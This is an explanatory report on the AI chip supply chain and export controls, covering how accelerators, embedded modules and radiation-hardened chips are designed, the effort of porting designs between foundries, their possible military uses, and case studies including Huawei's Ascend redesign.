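# Control of the AI chip supply chain and the military use of advanced chips

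## What AI chips are, who makes them, and what armed forces use them for

AI chips are computer chips that perform the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence models at very high speed. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of it is done by graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw images in video games. A GPU contains thousands of small calculating units that work at the same time, which suits scientific computing as well as AI. The world's five fastest supercomputers in June 2025 all used GPUs, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026).

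AI developers need these chips for training and inference. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers over a very large set of examples until its outputs are good enough to use. Inference means running the trained model on new material, such as a question or a photograph.

Armed forces have uses for both, and since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China on national security grounds. How far a government could use such chips, or the designs and factories behind them, for military purposes depends a good deal on the type of chip. It also depends on who controls the steps in making it, since no single company performs them all.

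### From design to data centre

The Nvidia H200 is a data-centre accelerator, a high-power chip for training and running large AI models in servers. It has been central to recent trade policy. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of it to particular Chinese customers, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

Nvidia designs the H200 but owns no factory. Its engineers decide how the chip's billions of transistors connect, and they lay them out under the rules of one particular manufacturing process. The factory's owner supplies those rules in a process design kit, a confidential package that also contains the device models and files designers need to make a layout that works in silicon. Nvidia also writes the programming tools that customers use with the chip. Software is a large part of the product, and more than half of the company's engineers work on software,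 according to the *Business* chapter of its annual report.

The layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The work starts with a mask set, the patterned plates used to print one particular design. Machines project the patterns onto round silicon wafers, layer upon layer. Nvidia buys wafers from both Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, but TSMC makes its leading accelerators. For the finest layers, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each generation of a foundry's manufacturing process is called a process node and has a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". The number is a label, though popular accounts, including *The Geopolitics of AI Chips will Define the Future of AI* by the investor Toews (2023), often take it for the width of a transistor.

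Chip designers and foundries now work together more closely than they once did. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how Nvidia's first data-centre GPUs used standard processes such as 90 nm, while recent ones use processes that TSMC has tailored to Nvidia. The chips have also grown to nearly the largest area that a mask can print in one exposure, so in the generation it launched in 2024, Nvidia began joining separate pieces of silicon into one processor.

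Until the 1980s, chip companies generally made the chips they designed. Stratechery's *Chips and China* (2022) traces the split between design and manufacturing to Morris Chang, who founded TSMC after watching American designers fail to raise the money for their own factories. A factory is enormously expensive but each additional chip is cheap to make, so a foundry that pools orders from many designers can afford a factory that few of them could afford alone. Nvidia started in 1993 with $20 million, while TSMC, by Toews's account, spent $20 billion on the plant that made Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200.

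Thousands of companies now design chips without owning a factory, for products ranging from household appliances to fighter jets. Most don't need an advanced process and keep ordering the same chip as long as they sell the product that uses it. This is why a TSMC plant that opened in 1990 was still running in 2022. Old processes also matter for military electronics, such as the chips in satellites.

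The processors TSMC makes hold little data, so an AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies stack memory chips on top of one another so that they fit right beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory and can move 4.8 terabytes a second, according to the company's specifications. A TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) then joins the memory and processor on a common base.

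The research group Epoch AI tracks logic wafers, memory and packaging separately in its *AI chip components documentation* because a shortage of any one of them stops production. In *AI chip supply chain constraints*, the group found that the shortage in 2025 was mainly in memory and packaging, while AI chips used only a modest part of the advanced logic wafers. In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI states that its estimates assume an accelerator uses up logic capacity 12 weeks before its sale, and memory and packaging capacity 8 weeks before.

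Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the products. Server builders put four or eight H200s into one machine and add ordinary processors, power supplies, cooling and fast links between the accelerators. The data centre supplies electricity, more cooling and the network. Nvidia advertises systems in which hundreds of thousands of GPUs work together as one computer.

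Few users of AI chips own them. Cloud companies hold most of the world's supply and rent out time on the chips, as Toews noted in 2023, so a customer can train a model without ever possessing the hardware.

### Three classes of chip

The plainest difference between the relevant chips is how much power they use. One H200 draws up to 700 watts, and eight of them in a server draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the machine. Newer accelerators need more. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Nvidia's B300, from 2025, at 1,100 watts. Prices run to tens of thousands of dollars a chip, and they estimate that a B300 costs almost five times as much as a top server processor from Intel or AMD. Such hardware has to be housed in a building, or at the smallest in a vehicle or ship with spare generating capacity.

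An embedded module is a small, low-power computer that a manufacturer builds into another device. Nvidia's Jetson Orin family is the usual example. According to Nvidia's specifications, the smaller modules measure about 7 by 4.5 centimetres, and the family's power use ranges from 7 to 75 watts. The modules are much cheaper than accelerators, even after Nvidia raised their prices in July 2026. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists Orin modules at $349 to $3,199 each for orders of a thousand or more.

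A Jetson Orin is in some respects a scaled-down accelerator. The largest version reaches 275 trillion simple operations a second at up to 60 watts, and the H200 reaches 3,958 trillion at up to 700 watts. At its peak, the H200 does roughly 14 times the work for 12 times the power, so the Orin is not much less efficient. But the H200 moves data to and from its memory about 23 times as fast, which matters greatly for large models, and it has dedicated links for joining many accelerators together.

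The industrial version of the module has advantages outdoors. Nvidia's *Jetson FAQ* rates it to work from −40 to 85 °C and to keep running through an 11-millisecond shock of 50 times the force of gravity. Ordinary Orin modules have a narrower temperature range, and Nvidia gives a shock rating for them only when they are switched off.

Radiation-hardened chips are built to keep working in space or after a nuclear blast. A single charged particle can flip a stored bit or cause a short circuit, and long exposure to radiation slowly ruins the transistors. The best-known example is the RAD750, which the defence company BAE Systems re-engineered from a commercial IBM processor. It is extremely slow compared with a phone's processor and draws about 5 watts. BAE Systems' *RAD750® radiation-hardened PowerPC microprocessor* (2025) lists clock speeds of 110 to 200 megahertz, on 250 nm and 150 nm processes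 that the leading chipmakers moved beyond decades ago.

Buyers accept this because they need reliability. The 150 nm version tolerates a total radiation dose of one million rads, and BAE Systems puts its error rate in high orbit below 1.6 flipped bits per ten billion bits per day. At that rate, a million bits of storage would have less than one error in 17 years. Public prices are scarce and old. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems moves into third generation rad-hard processors* quotes a company manager who put the RAD750's predecessor at about $200,000 a board and expected the new chip to cost about the same.

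Faster radiation-hardened chips are being tested. NASA JPL's *Hello Universe* reports that the laboratory has been testing a processor from Microchip Technology since February 2026, and that early results suggest it has 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use. BAE Systems also has a successor chip, the Endura. Kuper's *BAE demonstrates radiation-hardened processor for next-gen space missions* describes tests of the Endura in both natural space radiation and "strategic" conditions, the industry's term for radiation from nuclear weapons.

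### What armed forces need chips for

An armed force needs a data centre full of accelerators to train a large AI model, just as a commercial AI company does. It also needs one to run a large model for many users at once, whether they are drafting plans or translating documents. Intelligence analysis often requires similar computing, because searching years of satellite images for a type of vehicle, or transcribing intercepted calls, means repeating inference over an enormous archive. The chips for all of this work can be far from the fighting. A bank could use a server one month and an air force could use it the next with no change to the hardware, which makes military use of accelerators hard to see from outside.

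Weapon simulation also happens in data centres, but it often needs more precise arithmetic than AI does. Small rounding errors can accumulate in physics calculations such as models of airflow around a missile or of a nuclear explosion. Scientists therefore often use 64-bit numbers, which carry far more digits than the 16-bit and shorter numbers that suffice for most AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's best chips of each year peaked in 2022 with the H100 and has fallen since. A newer accelerator can therefore be much better at AI but worse for weapons calculations that need 64-bit precision.

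Guiding a drone requires an embedded module. The drone's computer has to recognise a road, a vehicle or a landmark in the camera picture and steer accordingly, all on battery power. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, it cannot send the picture to a data centre for processing. Most Orin modules accept several cameras directly, and Nvidia recommends the mid-range Orin NX for drones and handheld devices. An H200 would be useless on the drone because it needs 28 times the maximum power of the smallest Orin modules and has to be installed in a server. However, engineers can train the drone's recognition model on accelerators such as the H200 and then load the finished model onto the module.

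Satellites have traditionally used radiation-hardened chips. The US Defense Department has used RAD750 technology in military communications satellites and in the Global Positioning System, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Microprocessor hardened to survive in space*. A BAE Systems director told MilsatMagazine (2025) that RAD750 computers had powered more than 100 satellites and had a key role in the navigation payload of GPS III, the newer generation of GPS satellites. Space is now less strictly reserved for hardened chips. Nvidia lists space computing among the applications of its Orin modules, and an operator that flies many cheap satellites for a few years each may accept failures that the operator of a GPS satellite would not.

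### The terms of export control

Governments use export controls to try to keep some of these chips from foreign armed forces. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Whether an AI chip needs one under US rules depends largely on its performance and destination. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US-controlled goods. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that factories abroad make with US technology or equipment, so the US government can restrict sales of chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Diversion means passing controlled goods to a buyer or use that the licence or the rules do not allow.

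### What "redirecting" chips to weapons can mean

People who talk about redirecting AI chips to weapons may mean quite different acts. The difference matters because an army that buys ten thousand accelerators still can't make them.

The most direct act is to put finished chips to military use. For example, a ministry moves a data centre from civilian to military work, or a drone maker orders modules through a distributor. The chips already work, so the obstacles are getting them despite export rules and finding a task that suits their power, heat and fragility. Evidence comes from weapons that investigators have taken apart, tenders (published requests for suppliers to offer goods, often issued by military units), and licence and trade records.

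A government might also want another factory to make an existing design if it had obtained an accelerator's design files, or if it controlled a foundry and had lost access to TSMC. The difficulty is technical, because engineers drew the design to one foundry's process design kit and the mask set fits that foundry's process. For an accelerator, the new manufacturer must also find high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Engineering analysis can show how much of the design work engineers would have to repeat, and records of past transfers show how long it took.

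A government might also want to use an AI chip factory to make a different, military design. For example, it might order a foundry to stop making AI accelerators and make missile processors. This is conceivable because foundries make many designs on the same machines. But someone must first design the military chip for that foundry's process, pay for a new mask set and test the result. The process may also be unsuitable, since some military chips, such as BAE Systems' RAD750, are made in a specially hardened one. The government also needs either legal power over the factory or an order large enough to interest its owner. The best evidence on these points comes from audits of defence chip programmes and from the structure of the foundry market.

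## What ties a chip design to one factory process and one product

A finished chip design contains two descriptions of the same circuit. The logic description specifies what the chip does with its data at every tick of its clock, and in principle engineers could use it to make the chip at any suitable factory. The layout specifies the shape and position of every transistor and wire, and it works only in the process it was designed for. Making an existing chip at another foundry therefore requires producing a new layout from the old logic, and most of the difficulties begin with that step.

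### From logic description to working chip

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software for nearly all of this work. The stages overlap, and engineers who find a fault late often have to return to an earlier stage.

Once engineers have planned the product and divided the chip into blocks, they write the logic description. It looks like a computer program but describes circuits, specifying which values the chip stores and which operations turn them into new values before the next clock tick. Designers of large chips typically write only 20 to 30% of this code themselves and license the rest as ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from Arm. Then they simulate the chip with millions of random inputs and prove some of its properties mathematically.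 This checking, called verification, can take up to 70% of a project's effort, and hardly any of it depends on the foundry.

A chip design first becomes tied to a factory process during synthesis, when a program converts the logic description into a network of logic gates. The program picks the gates from a standard-cell library, a catalogue of small circuits that the foundry or a specialist supplier has already laid out. Cells have a standard height so that they fit together in rows. The library for TSMC's 2 nm process contains tens of thousands of cells because each gate comes in many versions that trade speed against power.

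Other programs then place every cell on the chip and connect the cells through layers of metal wiring, as many as 19 in a high-performance AI processor. Engineers must show that every signal gets through its gates and wires before the next clock tick, which comes 0.2 nanoseconds later at 5 gigahertz. The process design kit contains tables of each cell's delay at various voltages and temperatures, and for silicon that comes out faster or slower than intended. Another foundry's cells have different delays, so a layout that passes this test at TSMC may fail it at Samsung.

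The layout must also follow the foundry's geometric rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. An advanced process has thousands of these rules, in manuals that can exceed 1,000 pages. When the layout passes, the designers send it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. Software then alters the shapes to compensate for optical distortion, mask makers produce the mask set, and the factory starts processing wafers. When the first chips come back, engineers test them and usually find something to fix. According to Wong and colleagues, the first version rarely goes into production.

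| Step | What it takes from the process design kit | What a move to another foundry requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logic description | Almost nothing | Reuse, with changes if the new gates are too slow |
| Verification of the logic | Almost nothing | Reuse, except where the logic changes |
| Synthesis | Cell library, with delays and power use | A new run with the new library |
| Placement and routing | Cell outlines, connection points, wiring layers | A new layout |
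| Timing and power checks | Transistor models, cell delays, wire resistance and capacitance | New checks, and repairs where they fail |
| Rule checks | Geometric rules and the files that test them | New checks, and repairs where they fail |
| Mask set | The finished layout, which already follows the kit | A new mask set |
| Fabrication | Nothing; the foundry follows its own recipe | New wafers |
| Test | Test patterns for the chosen gates | New patterns and a new round of debugging |

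Access to these confidential kits depends on the customer. A foundry's closest partners, such as Apple and Nvidia, may see early versions three years or more before production, while universities usually get part of a kit many years after the process has matured. But Wong and colleagues note that even the closest partners never see the physical recipe, such as process temperatures and etching chemistry. Someone who stole both an Nvidia layout and the TSMC kit behind it would know what to print and how the transistors should behave, but not how to make them.

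A few design kits for older processes are public. Google and the American foundry SkyWater released one for a 130 nm process in 2020, and much of the academic research on automated design relies on it. Researchers can also generate an artificial kit for a newer process. *PROBE3.0* (2023) produces a cell library, wiring models and routing files for a predicted 3 nm process, in a form that commercial design software accepts. Researchers can use an artificial kit to estimate a chip's speed, power and area, but a chip designed with it can't be manufactured unless some factory's real process happens to match the kit.

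### Moving a design to another foundry

Two processes with the same name can differ in their basic dimensions. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* explains that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have no common standard for the spacing of transistor gates, the spacing of the finest wires or the height of a cell. So a layout drawn for one company's "2 nm" cells doesn't fit another's, even if the whole drawing is enlarged or shrunk. Creative Strategies' *The Competitive Landscape in the Global Semiconductor Foundry Industry* says that moving from TSMC or Samsung to Intel requires significant re-engineering and that customers rarely change foundry in the middle of a product's life.

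A chip design is easiest to move between related processes at a single foundry. TSMC designed its N6 process as a successor to N7, and TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* states that both use the same design flow and software. A customer can tape out an N7 design again for N6 without changing the chip's size, but still needs new masks.

Lu Dai, a vice president at the chip designer Qualcomm, would like logic descriptions to be fully portable between foundries. In Smith's *Qualcomm's Lu Dai on Bridging the Silicon Divide* (2026), an interview, he imagines a crisis in which a carmaker loses access to a 3 nm factory but can still use an old 28 nm one nearby. A 28 nm version of the chip at half the speed might be good enough for a few years. Dai calls this "somewhat wishful thinking", because nobody prepared the design for the move and the work takes a lot of labour. Some companies give the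 work to cheaper engineering teams abroad, but in his experience they often save less time and manpower than they expected.

A chip design is hard to move to another factory process partly because designers decide how much arithmetic to fit between two clock ticks based on the speed of the original process's gates. If the new gates are slower, they have to either lower the clock speed or divide the arithmetic into more steps and verify the chip again.

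Dai's emergency move to an older process would cause more problems for an AI accelerator than for a car chip. The largest accelerators nearly fill the 26 by 33 millimetre area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. If the older process fits half as many transistors in the same area, the designers must either leave out half of the calculating units or split the chip across two pieces of silicon and design the links between them. A car chip is much smaller, so its designers can enlarge it to fit the same circuits.

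Some blocks are not produced by synthesis, and these are often the hardest to move. In EEJournal's *A Design Methodology for Building Process-Independent Hardmacro IP*, a Kilopass marketing director describes moving one such block, the company's 4-megabit memory, between two foundries' 40 nm processes. The layout team had built the block from a single two-transistor cell, which they copied into rows and then into four large arrays. To move it, they replaced the old foundry's table, which assigned each part of the drawing to a manufacturing layer, with the new foundry's table, and the software produced a new layout.

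The software also flagged the places where the two processes had no exact equivalent. For example, a cell might use layers C and D at one foundry and D and E at the other. An engineer corrected each case, ran the new foundry's rule check and repeated the final verification. All this took half as long as starting from scratch, but that figure comes from a company describing its own method, and the two processes were of the same generation. The memory's analogue circuits (charge pumps, voltage regulators and sense amplifiers) still needed tailoring to each foundry.

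For each manufacturing process, a foundry supplies a program that generates blocks of a processor's fast internal memory to the designers' specifications. When designers move a chip to another foundry, they run that foundry's program instead. The new blocks have different dimensions and delays, so the designers must rearrange the logic around them.

Analogue circuits are difficult to move to another foundry because they depend on exact electrical values. A digital gate only has to distinguish a one from a zero, but an amplifier or a voltage reference depends on how strongly each transistor conducts and how well pairs of components match. The president of IN2FAB, a company that sells migration services, described the problem on SemiWiki in about 2014. To make a 1,000-ohm resistor from a material with a resistance of 200 ohms per square, a designer draws a strip five squares long. If the new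 foundry's material has 100 ohms per square, the strip has to be ten squares long. The longer strip may overlap neighbouring components, and moving those changes the length of their wires.

A high-speed serial link, such as those that connect accelerators, combines digital and analog circuits. The sending end takes data from many parallel wires and transmits them one bit at a time, and the receiving end puts them back onto parallel wires. Engineers can resynthesize the link's digital parts with the new foundry's cells, but not the clock generator, output driver or receiving amplifier, which are analog.

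To move an analogue circuit to a new process, engineers first match every transistor, resistor and capacitor to the nearest component in the new design kit. Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate chip design software, describes how Samsung did this for a voltage reference it moved from its 14 nm process to its 5 nm process. Users define once how the old kit's devices and parameters correspond to the new kit's, and the software converts the circuit diagram. It then adjusts the circuit over hundreds of tests and combinations of operating conditions. Each analogue part of a serial link has to go through the same steps. Engineers then have to draw the layout, calculate the resistance and capacitance of its wires, simulate the link again and confirm on real silicon that it can exchange data with the chip at the other end.

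Designers can avoid some of this work by building the link from digital gates alone. *OpenSerDes* (2021) describes a link of this type on SkyWater's public 130 nm kit, running at several gigahertz, and argues that a conventional analogue link has to be redrawn from scratch for each new process. All-digital links are usually slower or use more power. AMD's latest accelerator has links rated at 224 gigabits a second, so an all-digital link of this type could not replace them. Designers usually license a link that a supplier has already proved in the new process, provided one exists and the supplier will sell it.

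A company can have a chip made at two foundries if it plans for both from the start, as Tesla did with AI5, a chip for its cars and robots. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*, Elon Musk said in November 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would make slightly different versions of the chip because they "translate designs to physical form differently". The goal is for Tesla's software to work identically on both versions. AI5 had taped out by April 2026, as TrendForce's *Musk Confirms AI5 Tape-Out, but Wrong TSMC Tag Triggers Social Media Mix-Up* reports. Tesla had both foundries' cooperation, which a company under export restrictions might not get. Huawei was under such restrictions when it had to change foundries.

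### What a new layout costs

The most widely quoted design costs come from one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). The table lists IBS's 2022 estimates, which are maximums, from ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*. It also lists mask costs from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* and mask layer counts from ECIA, an association of electronics suppliers.

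| Process node | Cost of designing a chip (ETNews, from IBS) | Cost of a mask set (SemiAnalysis) | Mask layers (ECIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about $40 million | over $1 million | 40 to 50 |
| 7 nm | up to $217 million | over $10 million | 80 to 85 |
| 5 nm | up to $416 million | no figure | about 100 |
| 3 nm | up to $590 million | approaching $40 million | no figure |

IBS estimated that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) gives the same figure, citing a Taiwanese newspaper's unnamed industry sources. Because the figures are identical, they probably come from a single estimate.

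These estimates are probably too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* shows that between 2014 and 2018, IBS's estimate for a 16 or 14 nm chip fell from about $310 million to $106 million, and its estimate for a 28 nm chip fell from about $85 million to $51 million. A similar reduction would bring a 5 nm chip down to about $280 million. The start-up Innovium built its first networking chip with $150 million. No company really starts from scratch, since it reuses licensed blocks, old code and what its engineers already know. The article still concludes that the headline figures have the right order of magnitude for leading-edge chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cites a Reuters figure in the same range, upwards of $500 million for OpenAI's first AI chip.

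Moving an existing chip design to another factory process should cost less than designing a new chip. Of the $725 million for a 2 nm chip, IBS attributes about $314 million to software and $154 million to verification, and most of both would carry over if the logic stayed the same. The remaining $257 million or so includes architecture and licensed logic, which would also carry over. On these figures, a move at the leading edge might cost between tens of millions of dollars and $250 million. A large state could afford even the upper figure, though it would be a lot to spend on a few thousand military chips.

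### How long a move takes

Designing a large new chip can take well over a year. A manager at the design software company Ansys told Semiconductor Engineering that a new Apple chip takes 18 months and hundreds of designers. Wong and colleagues put the wait from tape-out to the first chips at 8 to 12 weeks in one passage and wafer processing at three to four months in another. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* cites Reuters for a wait of about six months for a 3 nm design, unless the customer pays for faster service.

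The lower figures probably describe urgent first batches and the higher ones ordinary production. When TSMC was preparing its 3 nm process in 2021, its chief executive told investors that production would start in the second half of 2022 but would bring in revenue only in early 2023, because the wafers take so long to make. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* put the number of processing steps at well over 1,000.

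A serious fault found in testing can require new masks and another manufacturing run. A small repair may need new masks only for the wiring layers, but a large one can require a full set. A team that needs two attempts could therefore wait half a year or more for wafers, even if it draws the layout quickly.

### What automation has shortened

Design work is getting faster, in some cases much faster. Wong and colleagues describe moving the cell library as the first step in changing foundries and the one that causes the most rework. Nvidia used to assign eight people to this step for about 10 months each time it adopted a new process. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that an AI program now converts the 2,500 to 3,000 cells overnight on one GPU, and that the results match or beat those of human designers. But he also said that verification is the main holdup for a new GPU, according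 to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* adds that the company is still a long way from designing chips without human input.

Analogue circuits have seen smaller gains. TSMC calls moving analogue blocks by hand "tedious and time-consuming" and offers customers an automated flow for moving them between its own processes. Semiconductor Digest reported that in early trials of a flow TSMC developed with the software company Cadence, moving common analogue blocks from 5 or 4 nm to 3 nm took less than half as long as it did by hand. Old chips can be even quicker to move. IN2FAB's president wrote that his company could usually move one to a new foundry in weeks, even when little remained of the design except a layout file and a list of connections. He was advertising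 a service, but the claim is plausible for small chips on old processes, and armed forces use many such chips.

In 2026, researchers began giving much more of the job to AI agents. The agents in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) took three blocks that mix analogue and digital circuits from a written specification through layout to the final checks. One was a clock generator of the type used in serial links. In *ReLay*, Chu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a finished analogue layout into a program that can redraw it. A user can then draw the same circuit for another process by changing one line of configuration. The system could make an old or stolen layout more useful, though so far it works only with processes whose design kits it has.

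All of these researchers worked with public kits for old processes, and moving the designs still required judgement. *Analog-DB* (2026) reports 23 versions of voltage regulators on three public kits. All of them met their specifications, but "no port was mechanical". In one port, the automatic conversion chose low-voltage transistors for a 3.3-volt supply, and they had to be replaced with a sturdier type.

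Confidentiality slows research on newer processes. *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026) moved an AI-designed converter from a generic 45 nm kit to TSMC's 65 nm process, but could not show TSMC's files to its AI tool. It instead used scripts to substitute the components and a separate program, run locally, to adjust their sizes. The converter worked well in simulation. A foundry, or a state with capable AI models on its own computers, would not have this problem.

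*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), a benchmark from November with 33 tasks that run from specification to physical layout, is the clearest measure of what agents can do unaided. Six agents made 396 attempts, and 25.0% of their final digital designs and 35.2% of their final analogue designs met all the requirements. The agents had trouble with effects that cross from one design stage to another, and with repairing faults even after a diagnosis. Engineers can improve on these rates by running an agent many times and keeping whatever passes the checks, but an accelerator contains many blocks that all have to work together.

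Companies are already using such methods on commercial chips. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that it and the chip company Broadcom had taken an accelerator named Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's models speeding up parts of the work. That is half the time the Apple chip took, and Jalapeño was a completely new design. The nine months may leave out some earlier work, since Reuters reported in early 2025 that OpenAI was close to finishing its first chip design. Broadcom also had long experience of turning logic into layouts. In September, Synopsys introduced seven specialised design agents and planned to make them generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

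If this continues, engineering labour will become less of an obstacle to moving a design to another factory process. The masks will still cost as much, and the wafers will still take as many weeks to make. A foundry will still be able to withhold its design kit or refuse the order.

### Why a finished chip suits one kind of product

A chip that works perfectly can still be useless in a particular device, and power is usually the first obstacle. Take a battery that stores 200 watt-hours, about as much as two large laptop batteries. Running time is stored energy divided by power:

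- an embedded module at 25 watts runs for 200 ÷ 25 = 8 hours;
- an H200 at 700 watts runs for 200 ÷ 700 = 0.29 hours, or about 17 minutes;
- eight H200s at 5,600 watts run for about 2 minutes.

The figures for the H200 don't include the rest of the server. On a drone, the battery would also have to power the motors, which would have to lift the server. The H200 does far more operations than a drone needs, and it can't be cut into smaller chips.

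Nearly all of that power turns into heat. A metal plate or a small fan can cool a 25-watt module. A 700-watt accelerator needs liquid cooling or a large heat sink with strong airflow, and a sealed missile body has neither. Even on a truck or ship with enough electricity for a server, the cooling takes up space.

A chip's temperature limits come from the range over which designers check it. Wong and colleagues give a typical range of 0 to 105 °C for a consumer chip and −40 to 125 °C for a car chip. A chip may well work outside its range, but nobody has checked that its signals arrive on time there. Aerospace and car chips may also spend up to 1,000 hours in heated stress tests, compared with 72 to 168 hours on average. Chips designed for the military have further requirements.

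An accelerator also depends on the parts around it. Its processor is of little use without the high-bandwidth memory in the same package, and the package needs a circuit board that can deliver hundreds of amperes at about one volt. A general-purpose processor has to start the accelerator and send it programs and data. OpenAI's partners had to design a board, a rack and a network for Jalapeño along with the chip. By contrast, an embedded module includes its own general-purpose processor and memory, so a manufacturer can plug it into a small carrier board with a camera.

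Every chip also needs software, including drivers that let the operating system control it and compilers that translate programs into its instructions. IBS estimates that the software for a 2 nm chip costs $314 million, which suggests how much work this can be. An armed force that buys a popular commercial chip gets most of the software with the hardware, but it would have to write much of the software itself for a new chip made to its own design.

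### What a factory line can make, and where the argument stops

A foundry can print any design prepared for its process by loading a different mask set, so a government that took over an AI chip factory would still need the military design. The remaining work depends on what its engineers already have. If they have a layout for exactly this process, they need masks and a few months in the factory. If they have only the logic description, they must go through synthesis and every later step in the table above, with help from people who know the kit. If they have nothing, they must complete the whole design project, including verification. They could also load a logic description into field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. Companies do this to test designs before tape-out, but Wong and colleagues put the speed at about 50 megahertz, a small fraction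 of a finished processor's speed. That may be enough for a controller, but it would make a very poor AI accelerator.

Besides radiation hardening, a line for fast, dense logic may lack the high-voltage transistors or built-in permanent memory that a military design calls for.

These ties constrain the use of existing chips much less than the making of new ones, because many existing chips are programmable. The wiring of a fixed-function circuit determines its task, such as decoding one video format, so a different task requires different wiring and new masks. A programmable chip reads its instructions from memory, and its owner can change them at any time.

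Most AI chips, including specialised ones, are programmable. OpenAI built Jalapeño only for language models but designed it to run any of them, so the same chip could run a model that answers customers' questions or one that summarises intelligence reports. Tesla designed AI5 mainly for cars and robots, but Musk has said the company could put surplus chips in its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware.

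A program that finds cars in video and one that finds tanks can use the same multiplications, with different numbers stored in the model. An engineer only has to train and load a different model to switch from one to the other. Drone makers who install commercial embedded modules need nothing more from the chip's designer or foundry, as long as the module suits the drone's power supply, weight and surroundings.

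## Chip designs that were moved from one factory to another

Apple, Intel and Huawei have each adapted one large processor design for two manufacturing processes. Apple planned for both processes from the start. Intel went back to an old process when its new one ran late, and Huawei had to find another foundry after the United States cut it off from TSMC.

### Apple's A9 and Intel's Rocket Lake

Apple's designers prepared two versions of the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s, one for Samsung's 14 nm process and one for TSMC's 16 nm process. Phones with each version went on sale in September 2015. Using a second foundry required more engineering and a second mask set, but it caused no visible delay because the designers worked on both layouts in parallel. The teardown company Chipworks measured Samsung's version at 96 square millimetres and TSMC's at 104.5, about 9% larger. In some early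 tests under constant heavy load, phones with the TSMC version ran clearly longer on a charge. Apple replied that battery life differed by only 2 to 3% in ordinary use.

Rocket Lake was a family of Intel desktop processors that went on sale in March 2021. Intel had designed their core for a 10 nm process and first sold it in laptops in 2019. The 10 nm process was years late and not yet suitable for fast desktop chips, so Intel redesigned the core for its old 14 nm process. Intel said the new core did up to 19% more work per clock cycle than the one it replaced.

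But the core took up much more room at 14 nm. The best Rocket Lake chip had eight cores, two fewer than its predecessor, on a piece of silicon about a third larger, and it needed about the same peak power of 250 watts. Rocket Lake arrived roughly a year and a half after the laptop version. Intel owned the design, both processes and the factories, so it needed no other company's cooperation.

### Huawei's redesign after 2020

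Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and phones, had a harder task because its old foundry could no longer supply it and the new one was less advanced. Its chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, was already among the world's best design teams. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors in late 2018, and both had designed the processors themselves.

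In 2019, Huawei launched the Ascend 910, a data-centre accelerator. Its main die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) did the calculations, and a second die handled input and output. *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) states that TSMC made the main die from 2019 to September 2020 on its N7+ process, which prints some layers with extreme ultraviolet light. The 910's rated speed was about the same as that of Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100.

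In 2020, the US Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and TSMC had to stop making chips for the company. The obvious replacement was SMIC, China's leading foundry. Huawei's old layout followed TSMC's design rules, so Huawei could not send it to SMIC unchanged. SMIC also had no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because export controls have kept them out of China.

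The successor, the Ascend 910B, first appeared in technical documents in October 2022. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip and have it made in China. Design took only part of that time. SMIC only began producing 7 nm chips in July 2021, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, so China had no suitable production line for the first ten months.

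The table compares the two chips. CSIS supplies the 910B's die area and dies per wafer, and CSET the other figures.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the main die | 456 mm² | 666 mm² |
| Dies per wafer, before defects | about 120 | about 80 |
| Active AI cores | 30 to 32 | 20 to 25 |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Memory shared by all cores on the die | 32 MB | 192 MB |
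| Top speed of external memory | 1.2 terabytes a second | 1.6 terabytes a second |
| Peak 16-bit operations a second | 320 trillion | 400 trillion |

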